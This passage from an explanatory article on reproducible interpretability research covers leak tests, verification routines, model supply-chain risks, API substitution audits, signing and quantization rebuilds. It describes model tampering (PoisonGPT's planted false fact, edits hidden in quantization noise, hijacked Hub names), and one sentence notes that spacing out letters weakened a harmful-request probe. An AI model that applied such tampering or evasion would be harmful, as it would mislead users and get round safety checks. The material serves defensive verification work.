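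The test runs a model on two texts that differ only in the last token and compares the activations at all earlier positions, layer by layer. In a correct model, the difference should be exactly zero. If it is not, the first layer with a difference is where information leaks backwards.

Most of the models Kim and colleagues were interested in are hybrids, which combine attention with state-space layers. The state-space layers carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each token. The code splits long texts into chunks and passes the summary from one chunk to the next. Kim and colleagues read six implementations of this step in Transformers 5.7.0 and found that two of them, for Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, added up the summaries along the wrong axis. They predicted that both models would leak.

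In both Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B, changing a token altered the logits at earlier positions. Zamba2-1.2B uses chunks of 256 tokens, and changing the token at position 400 altered the logits from position 256 onwards by up to 0.011. Nemotron-H-8B uses chunks of 128 tokens. It showed no difference in texts of up to 128 tokens, but a difference of 0.74 with 192 tokens. Replacing the faulty lines with the version used for Mamba2, on which the code was based, reduced the difference to exactly zero in both models. Kim and colleagues reported the Zamba2 bug to Hugging Face and proposed a fix.

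The fault is in plain PyTorch code that runs when certain optional GPU packages are missing. Kim and colleagues could not test the faster code that those packages provide. If that code is correct, the same checkpoint computes different functions depending on whether the packages are installed.

In the same audit, published in August 2026, three Falcon-H1 checkpoints with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters also had an apparently perfect difference of zero in every layer. But on these checkpoints the method failed its *positive control*, a test with a known fault that it should detect. The researchers introduced eight kinds of leak at three depths in each checkpoint, for a total of 24 faults per checkpoint. The method had found all 192 faults in eight other checkpoints, and in the exact layer each time, but it found none of the 24 in the Falcon-H1 models.

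The fault-injection code was running, so the researchers compared the outputs for the two texts directly. The outputs were identical even at the last position, where the tokens differed, which meant the input text had no effect on them. The deliberate leak copies information from later positions to earlier ones, but here the later positions held the same information for both texts, so the leak could not make the outputs differ. The problem wasn't obvious from the logits, which varied by position and had a plausible range.

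Kim and colleagues did not find out why the models had loaded in this state. The software had displayed two warnings, one about missing GPU packages and another about incompatible compiled extensions, but they did not test whether either problem was responsible. They did find that the embeddings of the two different tokens differed by only 4 × 10⁻²³, so the inputs were practically the same before they reached the first layer. Missing code for the state-space layers would not explain that by itself. A problem with loading or scaling the embeddings seems more likely.

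The result is therefore not evidence of a defect in the published Falcon-H1 files. In a later test on longer texts, the 1.5B model did respond to its input and showed no leak. The injected faults still had no effect, this time because the test code did not match the format of the layers' output. Kim and colleagues call that result provisional.

If switching off a feature does not change a model's output, the feature may be unimportant or the hook may have failed to attach. Researchers can tell which by using the same hook, in the same loaded model, to make a change that must affect the output.

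Kim and colleagues also had to lengthen their test texts. Their first survey used texts of 48 tokens, which fit within a single chunk, so it would have missed the fault in Zamba2. Inspecting the attention masks would not have helped, since that method found none of the 192 injected faults. The masks were all set correctly, and the faults were elsewhere.

### A test routine

The tests below take a few minutes for a small model. They are worth running once for each combination of model, wrapper and library version, and again after any upgrade.

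First, compare the wrapper with the original, using raw weights, 32-bit numbers and eager attention. This example does so for Pythia-70M-deduped:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

name = "EleutherAI/pythia-70m-deduped"
hf = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, torch_dtype=torch.float32, attn_implementation="eager").eval()
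tl = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name, device="cpu", dtype=torch.float32)
tl.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)  # old hook names, raw weights

ids = torch.randint(1000, 40000, (2, 300))        # two prompts of 300 tokens
with torch.no_grad():
    ref = hf(ids, output_hidden_states=True)
    logits, cache = tl.run_with_cache(ids)

for i in range(tl.cfg.n_layers - 1):
    a, b = cache[f"blocks.{i}.hook_resid_post"], ref.hidden_states[i + 1]
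    print(i, (a - b).abs().max().item())
print("logits", (logits - ref.logits).abs().max().item())
```

The loop leaves out the last layer because Transformers usually applies the final normalization before it stores that entry, and the resulting mismatch would look like an error in the wrapper. In a real study, both loading calls should name the same commit. The code gives both models the same token numbers, so it doesn't test the tokenizer. That requires passing the same text through both libraries and confirming that the token numbers match, including any start-of-text token.

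If the results differ, the first place where they do so is a good clue to the cause. TransformerLens' debugging guide lists these among the common ones:

| Where the difference appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | Missing scaling factor, as in Gemma and T5 |
| Attention output, though queries, keys and values match | Wrong number of key and value heads |
| Logits, though queries, keys and values are close | Wrong rotary base or scaling |
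| Extreme logits only | Missing cap on the size of logits |
| Only after weight processing | One of the processing steps, or a misplaced hook |

The prompts should be longer than any window or chunk in the model's configuration. The guide suggests starting with a single token, which is a good way to find simple errors. But a one-token prompt can't reveal a wrong attention scale or rotary base, because with only one token to attend to, the attention weight is 1 whatever the score.

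Running both versions in 64-bit precision can show whether a small difference is just rounding, because rounding errors should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude while a real error stays roughly the same size. For the leak test, Kim and colleagues instead varied the size of the change to the input. The leak in Zamba2 grew with the size of the change, but differences of about 0.00001 in two other models did not, so they dismissed those differences as rounding.

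The next step is to turn on any weight processing the study will use and compare log-probabilities. If they no longer match, turning the processing steps on one at a time can identify the one responsible. The comparison then needs repeating with the study's own hardware, number type and attention code, since the GPT-2 scaling bug did not appear in eager mode.

The next check is to add a known vector to the residual stream after one layer, for every prompt in a batch of at least two. The activation at that point should change by exactly that vector (apart from rounding), earlier layers should not change, and the logits should change for every prompt. If only the first prompt changes, the code probably has the `output[0]` bug. Making the same change in the original model with an ordinary PyTorch hook should give the same logits. The vector's entries must not all be equal, because LayerNorm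 cancels such a change and the logits would stay the same even if the hook worked.

Researchers can then check that the model responds to its input by running two different texts and confirming that the outputs differ. This would have exposed the Falcon-H1 problem immediately.

Finally, researchers should record the versions of Python, PyTorch, Transformers and the wrapper, along with the attention code, number type, hardware and processing settings. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* lists the attention code for every checkpoint and checks each file's SHA-256 hash before loading it. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) gives exact software versions, including Transformers 4.32.0 and flash-attn 2.8.3, for its tests of two Qwen models.

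Those Qwen models come with their own Python code in the Hub repository, which Transformers runs if the user permits it. The library version in `config.json` normally records which version of Transformers saved the configuration, and the publisher could later change the Python file without updating that entry. The paper treats the entry as fixing the version of the code, but only the repository's commit identifier fixes both the code and the configuration.

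## What are the risks of relying on outside hosts and packages?

People who repeat a study usually download its models, tools and software again from services that the original researcher does not control. Even if a researcher has checked a file once, it may be different or unavailable next year. Most documented changes are made in good faith. Deliberate tampering has had more publicity, but the best-known cases involving models are demonstrations by security researchers.

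### Names that lead somewhere else

A model's name on the Hub consists of an account and a repository, as in `EleutherAI/pythia-70m`. If the owner transfers the repository to another account, the Hub redirects the old name to the new one. The redirect works on the website and in download libraries, so old code keeps running (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*). It stops working if somebody creates a repository under the old name.

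An owner can also change what a name refers to in good faith, as EleutherAI did when it reused the names `pythia-14m` and `pythia-31m` for different models. A script that gives only the name still runs but loads the new model. A script that also gives the old commit should fail, because that commit now belongs to a different repository. The failure is inconvenient, but the user can see from it that something has moved.

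Companies that run models for customers also redirect requests for one model to a different one. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which is about twice the size, according to the company changelog cited in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Together AI announced the change, but a script that requested the old name would have kept getting fluent answers, so a user who hadn't read the changelog might not have noticed.

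### A second copy in another format

Converting a checkpoint to another format creates a second file under the same name, and the two files can later diverge. The Hub's conversion bot, which added safetensors copies to the Pythia repositories in 2023, opens pull requests instead of writing directly to the main branch. In EleutherAI's repository for the deduplicated 2.8B model, the bot's commit of 8 June 2023 is on a pull-request branch, and the owner can accept or ignore the request.

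Accepting a bot's pull request can obscure who made the file. *EleutherAI / pythia-70m-deduped*, a scan record from the security company Protect AI, lists the user stellaathena as the author of the commit that added the safetensors file to that repository. The commit has the bot's usual title and a pull-request number, so stellaathena probably accepted a file that the bot had made. Most users now load that file by default.

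Conversion is also a security risk, because a converter has to open the pickle file to read its weights, which can trigger hidden code. Trail of Bits found this weakness in the safetensors library's tool for converting PyTorch files when it reviewed the library in 2023. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model could take over the Hub's conversion service. An attacker could then have altered other models that people submitted for conversion, and sent pull requests to any repository under the name of the service's bot. This was a demonstration, and no actual attack is known. Owners who were used to accepting the bot's requests would have had little reason to suspect a bad one, though comparing the tensor hashes of the two formats would have revealed any altered weights.

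### Files and services that disappear

Well-documented losses of interpretability tools are hard to find, but losses of ordinary models are easier to document. When an owner deletes a Hub account, requests for its models return a "not found" error. Saraf and Balassiano found that Google's cloud platform Vertex AI still offered several models whose authors no longer had Hub accounts.

Losing an SAE would usually do more damage than losing a lens. Refitting a tuned lens for a small model takes little compute, and the new lens should behave much like the old one. But an SAE retrained with a different random seed has its features in a different order, and some of them will be different features. If the SAE from the first example disappeared, nobody could check the claim about feature 28500. Neuronpedia might still display the feature's label and example texts, but these do not contain its direction.

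Online services also need continued funding. DailyBench, which monitored five commercial language-model services, stopped after 40 days because of the cost, according to Chauvin and colleagues. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large models for interpretability researchers on computers funded by the US National Science Foundation. It is free for researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator. If the funding ends, researchers will be unable to repeat experiments that only NDIF can run, unless they have saved the activations or can find other hardware.

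### Deliberate tampering

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security, describes the best-known demonstration of these risks. In 2023, the company altered EleutherAI's model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under the account name "EleuterAI", which lacks the "h".

The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. A test about toxic language was unlikely to detect a false claim about the Moon, so this result does not justify Huynh and Hardouin's conclusion that evaluations can hardly detect such edits. Benchmarks are still a poor defence, since nobody can test every fact. Comparing the weights with EleutherAI's would have revealed the edit immediately.

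Hugging Face disabled the repository because Mithril Security had publicly admitted that the model was malicious, not because automatic scanning had caught it. Huynh told a reporter, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but had not mentioned the plan. Mithril was preparing to launch a product for proving where models come from, which gave it a commercial reason to stress the danger.

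A lookalike name works only if the user makes a mistake. Saraf and Balassiano, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker can sometimes get the exact name. When an owner deletes an account on the Hub, anyone can register its name again and create repositories with the old titles. The two ways this can happen look different to users:

| | Owner deletes the account | Owner transfers the model, then deletes the old account |
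|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | Downloads fail (status code 404) | The Hub redirects to the new owner (status code 307) |
| After somebody takes the name | Downloads work again, with the attacker's file | Downloads keep working, but now deliver the attacker's file |
| Warning to users | A period of errors | None |

Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned names and uploaded models with hidden code. When they deployed these models on Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, they gained access to the environments running the models. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names an attacker could take. They removed the hidden code after the tests and report no real attacks of this kind.

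Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano mention no similar change by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and they considered the underlying problem unsolved when they published in September 2025.

Many SAEs and lenses are hosted in personal accounts, which people may delete when they change jobs or lose interest. Readers can check whether an old link redirects to another account and, if so, whether the original account still exists. If the original account is gone, the link works only until somebody registers its name.

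Scanning for hidden code is useful, but the records can be incomplete. Protect AI lists nine versions of the Pythia-70M-deduped repository but had never scanned five of them, including the one that added the pickle file. This gap is probably less serious than it looks, because in November 2024 Protect AI scanned a later version, which should contain the same file.

The software that loads a model can also be unsafe. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, found that attackers could use malicious models to exploit flaws in Python libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and the FlexTok research project. FlexTok's developers updated their code in June 2025, Salesforce released a fix on 31 July 2025, and NVIDIA fixed its NeMo library in version 2.3.2. The NVIDIA and Salesforce flaws are both rated "high" severity.

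A package is *compromised* when an attacker publishes a malicious release under its name. Anyone who installs that release then runs the attacker's code, even if every model file is in a safe format. Interpretability libraries are exposed because they depend on PyTorch, Transformers and many smaller packages. The attacker would probably rather steal passwords than change activations, but a stolen Hub password or access token could let them replace the files in a researcher's repositories.

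No publicly known attack has targeted SAEs, lenses or the Pythia checkpoints. PoisonGPT comes closest, because it imitated Pythia's publisher. The field is not an obvious target because it is small and has little money in it, but tampering that changed only a few features could also go unnoticed for a long time.

### What a remote service lets a user check

Remote services avoid large downloads, but the user never holds the weights. With NDIF, a researcher writes an experiment using the nnsight library, which sends it to a server that has already loaded the model. Many users can share that loaded copy. Each experiment is described by an "intervention graph", which specifies which activations to read or change (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*).

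nnsight can check some of the software on the server. In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) added a function called `compare()`, which lists the versions of Python and its packages on the user's computer and on the server. It highlights differences in nnsight, Transformers and PyTorch. This is valuable because a change in Transformers can break an intervention without an error, as version 4.54 did. The description of the function mentions no check on the weights. nnsight also looks up the requested model on the Hub, but this identifies the repository that the user wants and not the numbers in the server's memory.

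Researchers can partly check those numbers themselves. According to the project's website, *NNsight and NDIF*, users can read a model's parameters as well as its activations, so they could request a sample of values from each weight matrix and compare them with the values at the same positions in the files on the Hub.

A stronger test recomputes part of the model:

1. Run a prompt on the server and save the activations that enter and leave one layer.
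2. Download only the weights for that layer, from a fixed commit.
3. Run the layer locally on the saved input.
4. Compare the result with the saved output, allowing for rounding.

This test is practical even if the whole model is too large for the researcher's computer. If the results match, the server almost certainly used those weights for that layer, or weights very close to them. Repeating the test for every layer, the embeddings and the unembedding would cover the whole model. NDIF could still set up its server to handle test prompts differently, but it has no apparent reason to. More likely problems are an outdated copy, a different number type or a change between two sessions.

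In a proposal for shared access to AI models, NDIF lists automatic model updates as a benefit because they would let a host respond quickly to newly discovered risks. That is a reasonable safety argument, but an automatic update would also change the model for anyone in the middle of a study, so the service would need to announce each update and keep the old version available.

Neuronpedia's feature pages are harder to check because they display stored results. If someone runs the example texts on a local copy and gets different feature strengths, they can't tell from the page alone whether the difference comes from the model, the SAE or the processing.

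### Testing a service that returns only text

Commercial services usually return text but no activations. Interpretability researchers use these services to label features and generate data, so they want to know which model produced the text. Statisticians describe tests for this by their *power*, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and their false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports a difference that isn't there.

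Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Their measure k(y, y′) counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test statistic is

average k within the trusted answers + average k within the service's answers − 2 × average k between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, the statistic should be close to zero. Suppose the trusted copy answers "the cat" and "the dog", and the service answers "a cat" and "a dog". The two answers within each group match at one position. The four pairs across the groups match at 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The statistic is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The researchers can shuffle the answers between the groups many times to find out how often chance alone would produce a value that high.

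With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services for Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, some by more than a different model would have. Lower precision, a watermark or a bug in the sampling code could also cause a difference, so the result does not show that 11 companies were cheating.

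In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later tested the same method on services that use a cheaper model for only some requests. When a compressed version supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, its chance of detecting the substitution was below 0.2 even when every answer came from the compressed version. This is much worse than Gao and colleagues' result, and Cai and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They also found that answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy across 100 prompts, even with random sampling turned off, so a user can't check a service just by comparing the text.

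*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports higher statistical power to detect partial substitution. The test ranks each answer from the service among many locally generated answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The test uses ordinary-looking prompts because a dishonest service could recognize unusual ones and send them to the right model.

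Researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies then tried to separate substitution from honest differences between services, in *API-TAIL* (2026). Honest services use different sampling temperatures, penalties for repetition and hidden instructions. These affect all of a service's answers, while partial substitution affects only some. The test gives each answer the score

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability under the claimed model), Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that point under the same model, and σₜ² is the variance. Suppose an answer has a total surprisal of 58, and the expected total is 40 with a standard deviation of 5. Its score is (58 − 40) / 5 = 3.6.

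The software first finds the single temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers generate honest answers locally under 16 to 19 settings and choose a count that no setting exceeds more than about 5% of the time.

The researchers tested 26 honest services and a range of substitute models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every honest service. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 comparisons. Their versions of the two older tests had no power in the settings they could compare, once the alarm threshold allowed for honest variation. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

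The three weak results matter for interpretability research because the substitute in each was the previous release of the same model at the same size, and an outdated release is one of the likelier honest mistakes. In one case, the test had zero power to detect the substitution. The test also treats several number types as legitimate, so it is not designed to detect a loss of precision that could change which SAE features are active.

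Passing such a test does not certify a service either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, used Gao and colleagues' test and flagged one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 as different from OpenAI's on two benchmarks. The study notes that a match would have applied only to the answers it had sampled.

### Testing whether a service has changed

These comparisons need either the claimed model's weights or a trusted source of its answers. For a closed model, a researcher may have neither, but can still record the service's behaviour at the start of a study and look for changes. Chauvin and colleagues do this with *border inputs*, prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely next token. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the top token, but tiny rounding differences can make the answer vary when there is a near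 tie. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so the same token appears every time.

If a model is equally likely to give either of two outputs, three samples will all match a quarter of the time even when the model hasn't changed, so one prompt is not enough to detect a change reliably. The researchers therefore used up to five prompts for each service and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found changes in eight, including Together AI's switch from Mistral to Ministral. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per service per year.

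In laboratory tests, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best text-only alternative scored 0.61 at the same cost. Its main limitation is that it detects changes from the starting point but can't show whether the service ran the right model to begin with. It also can't identify the cause of a change, which may be a new model, different hardware or a software fault. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

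Services that return log-probabilities allow even more sensitive monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that tracking them can detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the services available to the study through the gateway OpenRouter returned them.

A service can also run the model inside protected hardware that reports which software and weights it loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3% when their test server handled 64 requests at once. The service has to offer this feature, and the user has to trust the hardware maker.

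### The case for central hosting

Central hosting has advantages, and most of the checks described so far depend on it. A single checkpoint series for one of the larger Pythia models takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and EleutherAI has published many series. Few research groups could pay to store and deliver that much data for years. If each group kept its files on a university server, many would probably disappear when a student graduated or a grant ended.

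A shared host also makes faults easier to find. W. Li could compare five releases of the 2.8B models because EleutherAI had left all of them on the Hub, and outsiders can still recover the deleted lens hashes from the Git history. The Hub publishes file hashes, scans uploads for dangerous pickle code, and allows only EleutherAI's administrators to upload under EleutherAI's name. When a publisher corrects a file, every later user can get the correction from the same place.

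A shared service such as NDIF may be the only realistic way for researchers to study the internals of very large models that they can't afford to run themselves. Limiting researchers to models that fit on their own computers would make verification easier but would exclude many of the models that people most want to understand.

The main weakness is keeping only one copy of a tool or checkpoint and referring to it only by a name that can change. Researchers can fix both problems while still using the central host.

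### What each remedy prevents

A *mirror* is a second copy of the files in storage that the researcher or a partner controls. An archive with permanent identifiers, such as the DOIs that journals use, stores a fixed version of each deposit, and its identifier should still work if the original website moves. A *lock file* lists the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, and can include a hash for each.

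| Problem | Fixed commit | Mirror | Archive with permanent identifier | Lock file with hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File overwritten on the host | Prevents it | Prevents it, if the mirror does not update itself | Prevents it | No effect |
| Someone else takes the repository's name | Download fails instead of delivering the wrong file | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect |
| Host goes offline or owner deletes the file | No effect | Prevents loss | Prevents loss | No effect |
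| Attacker publishes a new malicious package release | No effect | Only if it also stores the packages | Only if it also stores the packages | Prevents installation |
| Remote service changes its model | No effect, unless the service accepts and honours commits | Only if the researcher can run the copy | Only if the researcher can run the copy | No effect |
| File was wrong from the start | No effect | Copies the fault | Preserves the fault | No effect |

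Saraf and Balassiano recommend always pinning the repository to a specific commit. For sensitive work, they recommend scanning the repository and then copying it to trusted storage. They also recommend searching a project's code for old model names, including in default settings, comments and example notebooks.

SAEs and lenses for small models take up so little space that their makers could easily archive them along with the configurations and training code. Archiving a full series of large checkpoints is much harder because of storage costs. Researchers who used eight checkpoints in a study can archive those eight if they have the space. If not, they can at least archive the commits and hashes, so that anyone with a surviving copy can prove it is the right one.

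Lock files also keep out security fixes. A project locked to NeMo 2.3.1 would still have the flaw that NVIDIA fixed in the next version. The best compromise is to keep the old lock file for repeating old experiments exactly, preferably on a computer with no stored passwords or network access, and to use updated packages for new work. Before switching, the researcher should run the same experiment in both environments and check that the results agree.

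## What do signatures and reproducible builds prove?

A fixed commit or a private mirror keeps a file from changing, but it doesn't show who made the file or what they made it from. A digital signature can show who released a file, and a reproducible build can show that one file came from another. Neither can show that the publisher picked the right file, and with Pythia the publisher picked the wrong one.

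### How a publisher signs a model

A publisher creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has changed the signed content or signed it with a different key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signing models, called OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its format, which covers a whole folder with one signature. With Sigstore, an open-source signing system, the process has five steps:

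1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and lists the names and hashes in a *manifest*.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a signing key and expires soon afterwards. The program then signs the manifest.
3. The program records the signature and certificate in a public log.
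4. The publisher uploads the signature as a separate file next to the model.
5. The user tells the checking program which identity to expect. The program checks the signature, certificate and log entry, then hashes the user's files and compares them with the manifest.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes two uses for the log. A company can monitor it for models that a rogue employee has signed in the company's name, and users can check a signature after the certificate has expired. Publishers can also use OMS with ordinary keys or company certificates.

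A separate hash for each file lets users check only the files they load, as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) points out. A Pythia user, for example, could check the safetensors file and skip the pickle file.

Signatures are a good defence against impostors. If EleutherAI signed its models, a user who checked for EleutherAI's signature would reject both PoisonGPT and a file from someone who had taken over an abandoned Hub name. But an impostor can produce a valid signature under another identity, so users have to know in advance which identity to expect. IBM's instructions for its Granite models give this identity, which is an email address.

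Adoption of model signing is still patchy. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint on the Hub, but its *Signature verification* calls this an experimental feature that may change in incompatible ways. Google and OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing models and datasets, on a system that signs models automatically on upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this system as an experimental prototype, so it doesn't show that Kaggle routinely signs models.

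*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites earlier research that found signing was rare on the Hub in 2023. Publishers can sign without waiting for the Hub to build a signing feature, as IBM has done, because the signature is a file in the repository. Makers of SAEs and lenses could do the same today.

### A valid signature on the wrong checkpoint

The Coalition for Secure AI says that a successful signature check assures users that they have the model "the Producer intended to release". Strictly, it shows only that they have the model the producer signed.

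Before EleutherAI's repairs, the single weight file under "step3000" in the Pythia-2.8B repository held weights from the end of training. If EleutherAI had signed each branch after uploading it, the manifest for "step3000" would have contained the wrong file's hash, and every user's check would have succeeded.

A checkpoint with a valid signature can still be labeled with the wrong training step. An OMS manifest lists files and their hashes, but Pythia's step number is a branch name and does not appear in any file name. Somebody could copy the whole signed folder from "step143000" to "step3000", and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the publisher would have to sign the model name, training run and step along with the files. OMS has an optional section for such details, but it was not yet in use when Maruseac and colleagues described the format in June 2025.

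Signing earlier would help more, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after creating it. If EleutherAI's training software had signed each checkpoint with its run and step, the upload script could have rejected any file whose signed step did not match the branch name. This would have caught the repeated weights in the 2.8B series, and also the stray 1B checkpoint, because its signed record would have listed a different run.

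Such a record might not have caught the `pythia-2.8b-deduped` error. If the software had copied the dataset's name from a mistaken setting, the record would have contained the wrong name and the signature would still have been valid. A hash of the text that the software actually loaded would have been much better evidence.

Google (2025) similarly notes, in discussing attacks, that the guarantee from signing assumes a trustworthy training system. More advanced cryptography has the same limit. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a remote service used a registered model for the main part of its computation, but states that this does not establish whether the right model was registered.

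### Repeating the build

In a reproducible build, a third party repeats the process that turned a source into a published file, then compares the result with the published file byte by byte. If they match, nobody has to trust the publisher's account of that process. Software developers have used this method for years, and more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian Linux can now be rebuilt exactly.

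A matching rebuild does not show that the source was right. For example, repeating the Hub bot's conversion of the faulty 2.8B files would have reproduced the wrong weights.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied a harder case, *quantization*, which compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. Someone other than the developer usually does this, and the developer's signature does not cover the compressed file. The person who compressed the file can sign it, but that signature shows only where the file came from, because a dishonest person could sign an altered version just as easily.

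In August 2026, Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most-downloaded Hub repositories in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Two had no weight file. For each of the other 198, they looked for the source weights, the version of the compression software, any calibration data, and a record of the computer and software settings that produced the file. The software computes the calibration data, a set of statistics showing which weights matter most, by running the model on sample text.

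| What the repository provides | Number out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any calibration data, including weights from the declared base model | 148 |
| The same, but with full-precision weights in the repository itself | 111 |
| Version of the compression software, on the model card | 19 |
| Compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings | 0 |
| Everything needed for a rebuild under Liu and Tsai's protocol | 0 |

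The figure of 148 is an upper limit because the base model declared for a fine-tuned model may be its parent, which has different weights. GGUF has no field for the build settings, so no file could have passed that part of the test through its own metadata, which makes the zero in the last row less surprising. The result shows that publishers don't record enough, but it doesn't show that the files are impossible to rebuild.

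To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all published by bartowski. They used the published source weights and calibration data and the software version named on each card.

| Information used | Files rebuilt exactly on x86 (Intel or AMD) | Files rebuilt exactly on ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and published inputs | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
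| Also the precision of each tensor | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Also a compiler setting, contraction, turned off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The precision setting matters because a name such as "Q4_K_M" only loosely describes a file. In the three Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had kept some tensors at 32 bits and given others more bits than the standard recipe does. The cards did not list these changes, but anyone can read the precision of each tensor from the compressed file. On x86, contraction was already off by default in the relevant software version, so a person with an ordinary PC could have rebuilt seven of the eight files by copying the precisions and leaving the compiler settings unchanged.

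The eighth file came from an older version of the software, which adapts its code to the processor of the computer that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations and matched at most 170 of the file's 339 tensors. The other two failures on ARM were trivial, because each involved one tensor in which blocks of zeros had different bytes but the same numerical values.

### Why a compiler setting changes the bytes

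A compiler turns a program's source code into instructions for a particular processor. Many processors can compute a × b + c in one instruction that rounds once, instead of multiplying, rounding, adding and rounding again. Merging the two operations is called *contraction*.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. With separate operations, the computer rounds the product to 1.02 and then gets 0. With contraction, it subtracts before rounding and gets 0.0001.

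Compression can amplify such a small difference. The software divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, or code, to be multiplied by the block's scale. For many compression types, it tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. If two scales have nearly equal errors, a rounding difference can change which one it keeps. A weight of 0.26, for example, becomes code 3 with a scale of 0.10 (a value of 0.30) but code 2 with a scale of 0.11 (a value of 0.22).

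Liu and Tsai compressed the same model on an ARM Mac and an x86 Linux computer, and the default settings gave different files for three of four compression types. With contraction turned off, the two computers' files matched for all four types. They tested quality for only one type and detected no loss of quality. The model's perplexity was 10.750 without contraction and 10.744 with it. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the most widely used software for GGUF files, did not yet turn contraction off by default.

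For most users, the differences are harmless. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they affected about 0.22% of the weights and were mostly very small. But an attacker could hide edits among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that a statistical test that tolerates differences between computers could miss about two million small, evenly spread edits to that model. They also made a targeted edit to the numbers representing a single word, after which the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistics flagged this edit, though an exact comparison would have.

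### What the study leaves open

Liu and Tsai say the repositories they name are best cases, because bartowski discloses more than most publishers. The success rate of seven in eight therefore can't be applied to the other repositories. Someone willing to guess the settings can rebuild at least three of the 198 representative files, but the true number is unknown.

The experiments cover compression with llama.cpp on CPUs, mostly of Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. One IBM Granite model from outside the sample gave similar results. Liu and Tsai did not test compression methods that run on GPUs. They repeated the earlier conversion from the developer's checkpoint to bartowski's full-precision file for only one model, and the result matched exactly.

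Rebuilding also can't detect a source model that somebody has designed to misbehave only after compression. The rebuilt file will match because nobody tampered with the compression itself.

### A probing study with an uncertain source

Interpretability researchers use compressed models when the original is too large for their hardware, or to find out whether compression changes a model's internals. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, could tell harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. One part of the study compared the 16-bit version of Qwen 2.5 32B with a 4-bit version.

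Schwarz measured how often a probe scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.824 for the 16-bit model and 0.828 for the four-bit model. Inserting spaces between the letters of the requests reduced these figures to 0.732 and 0.751.

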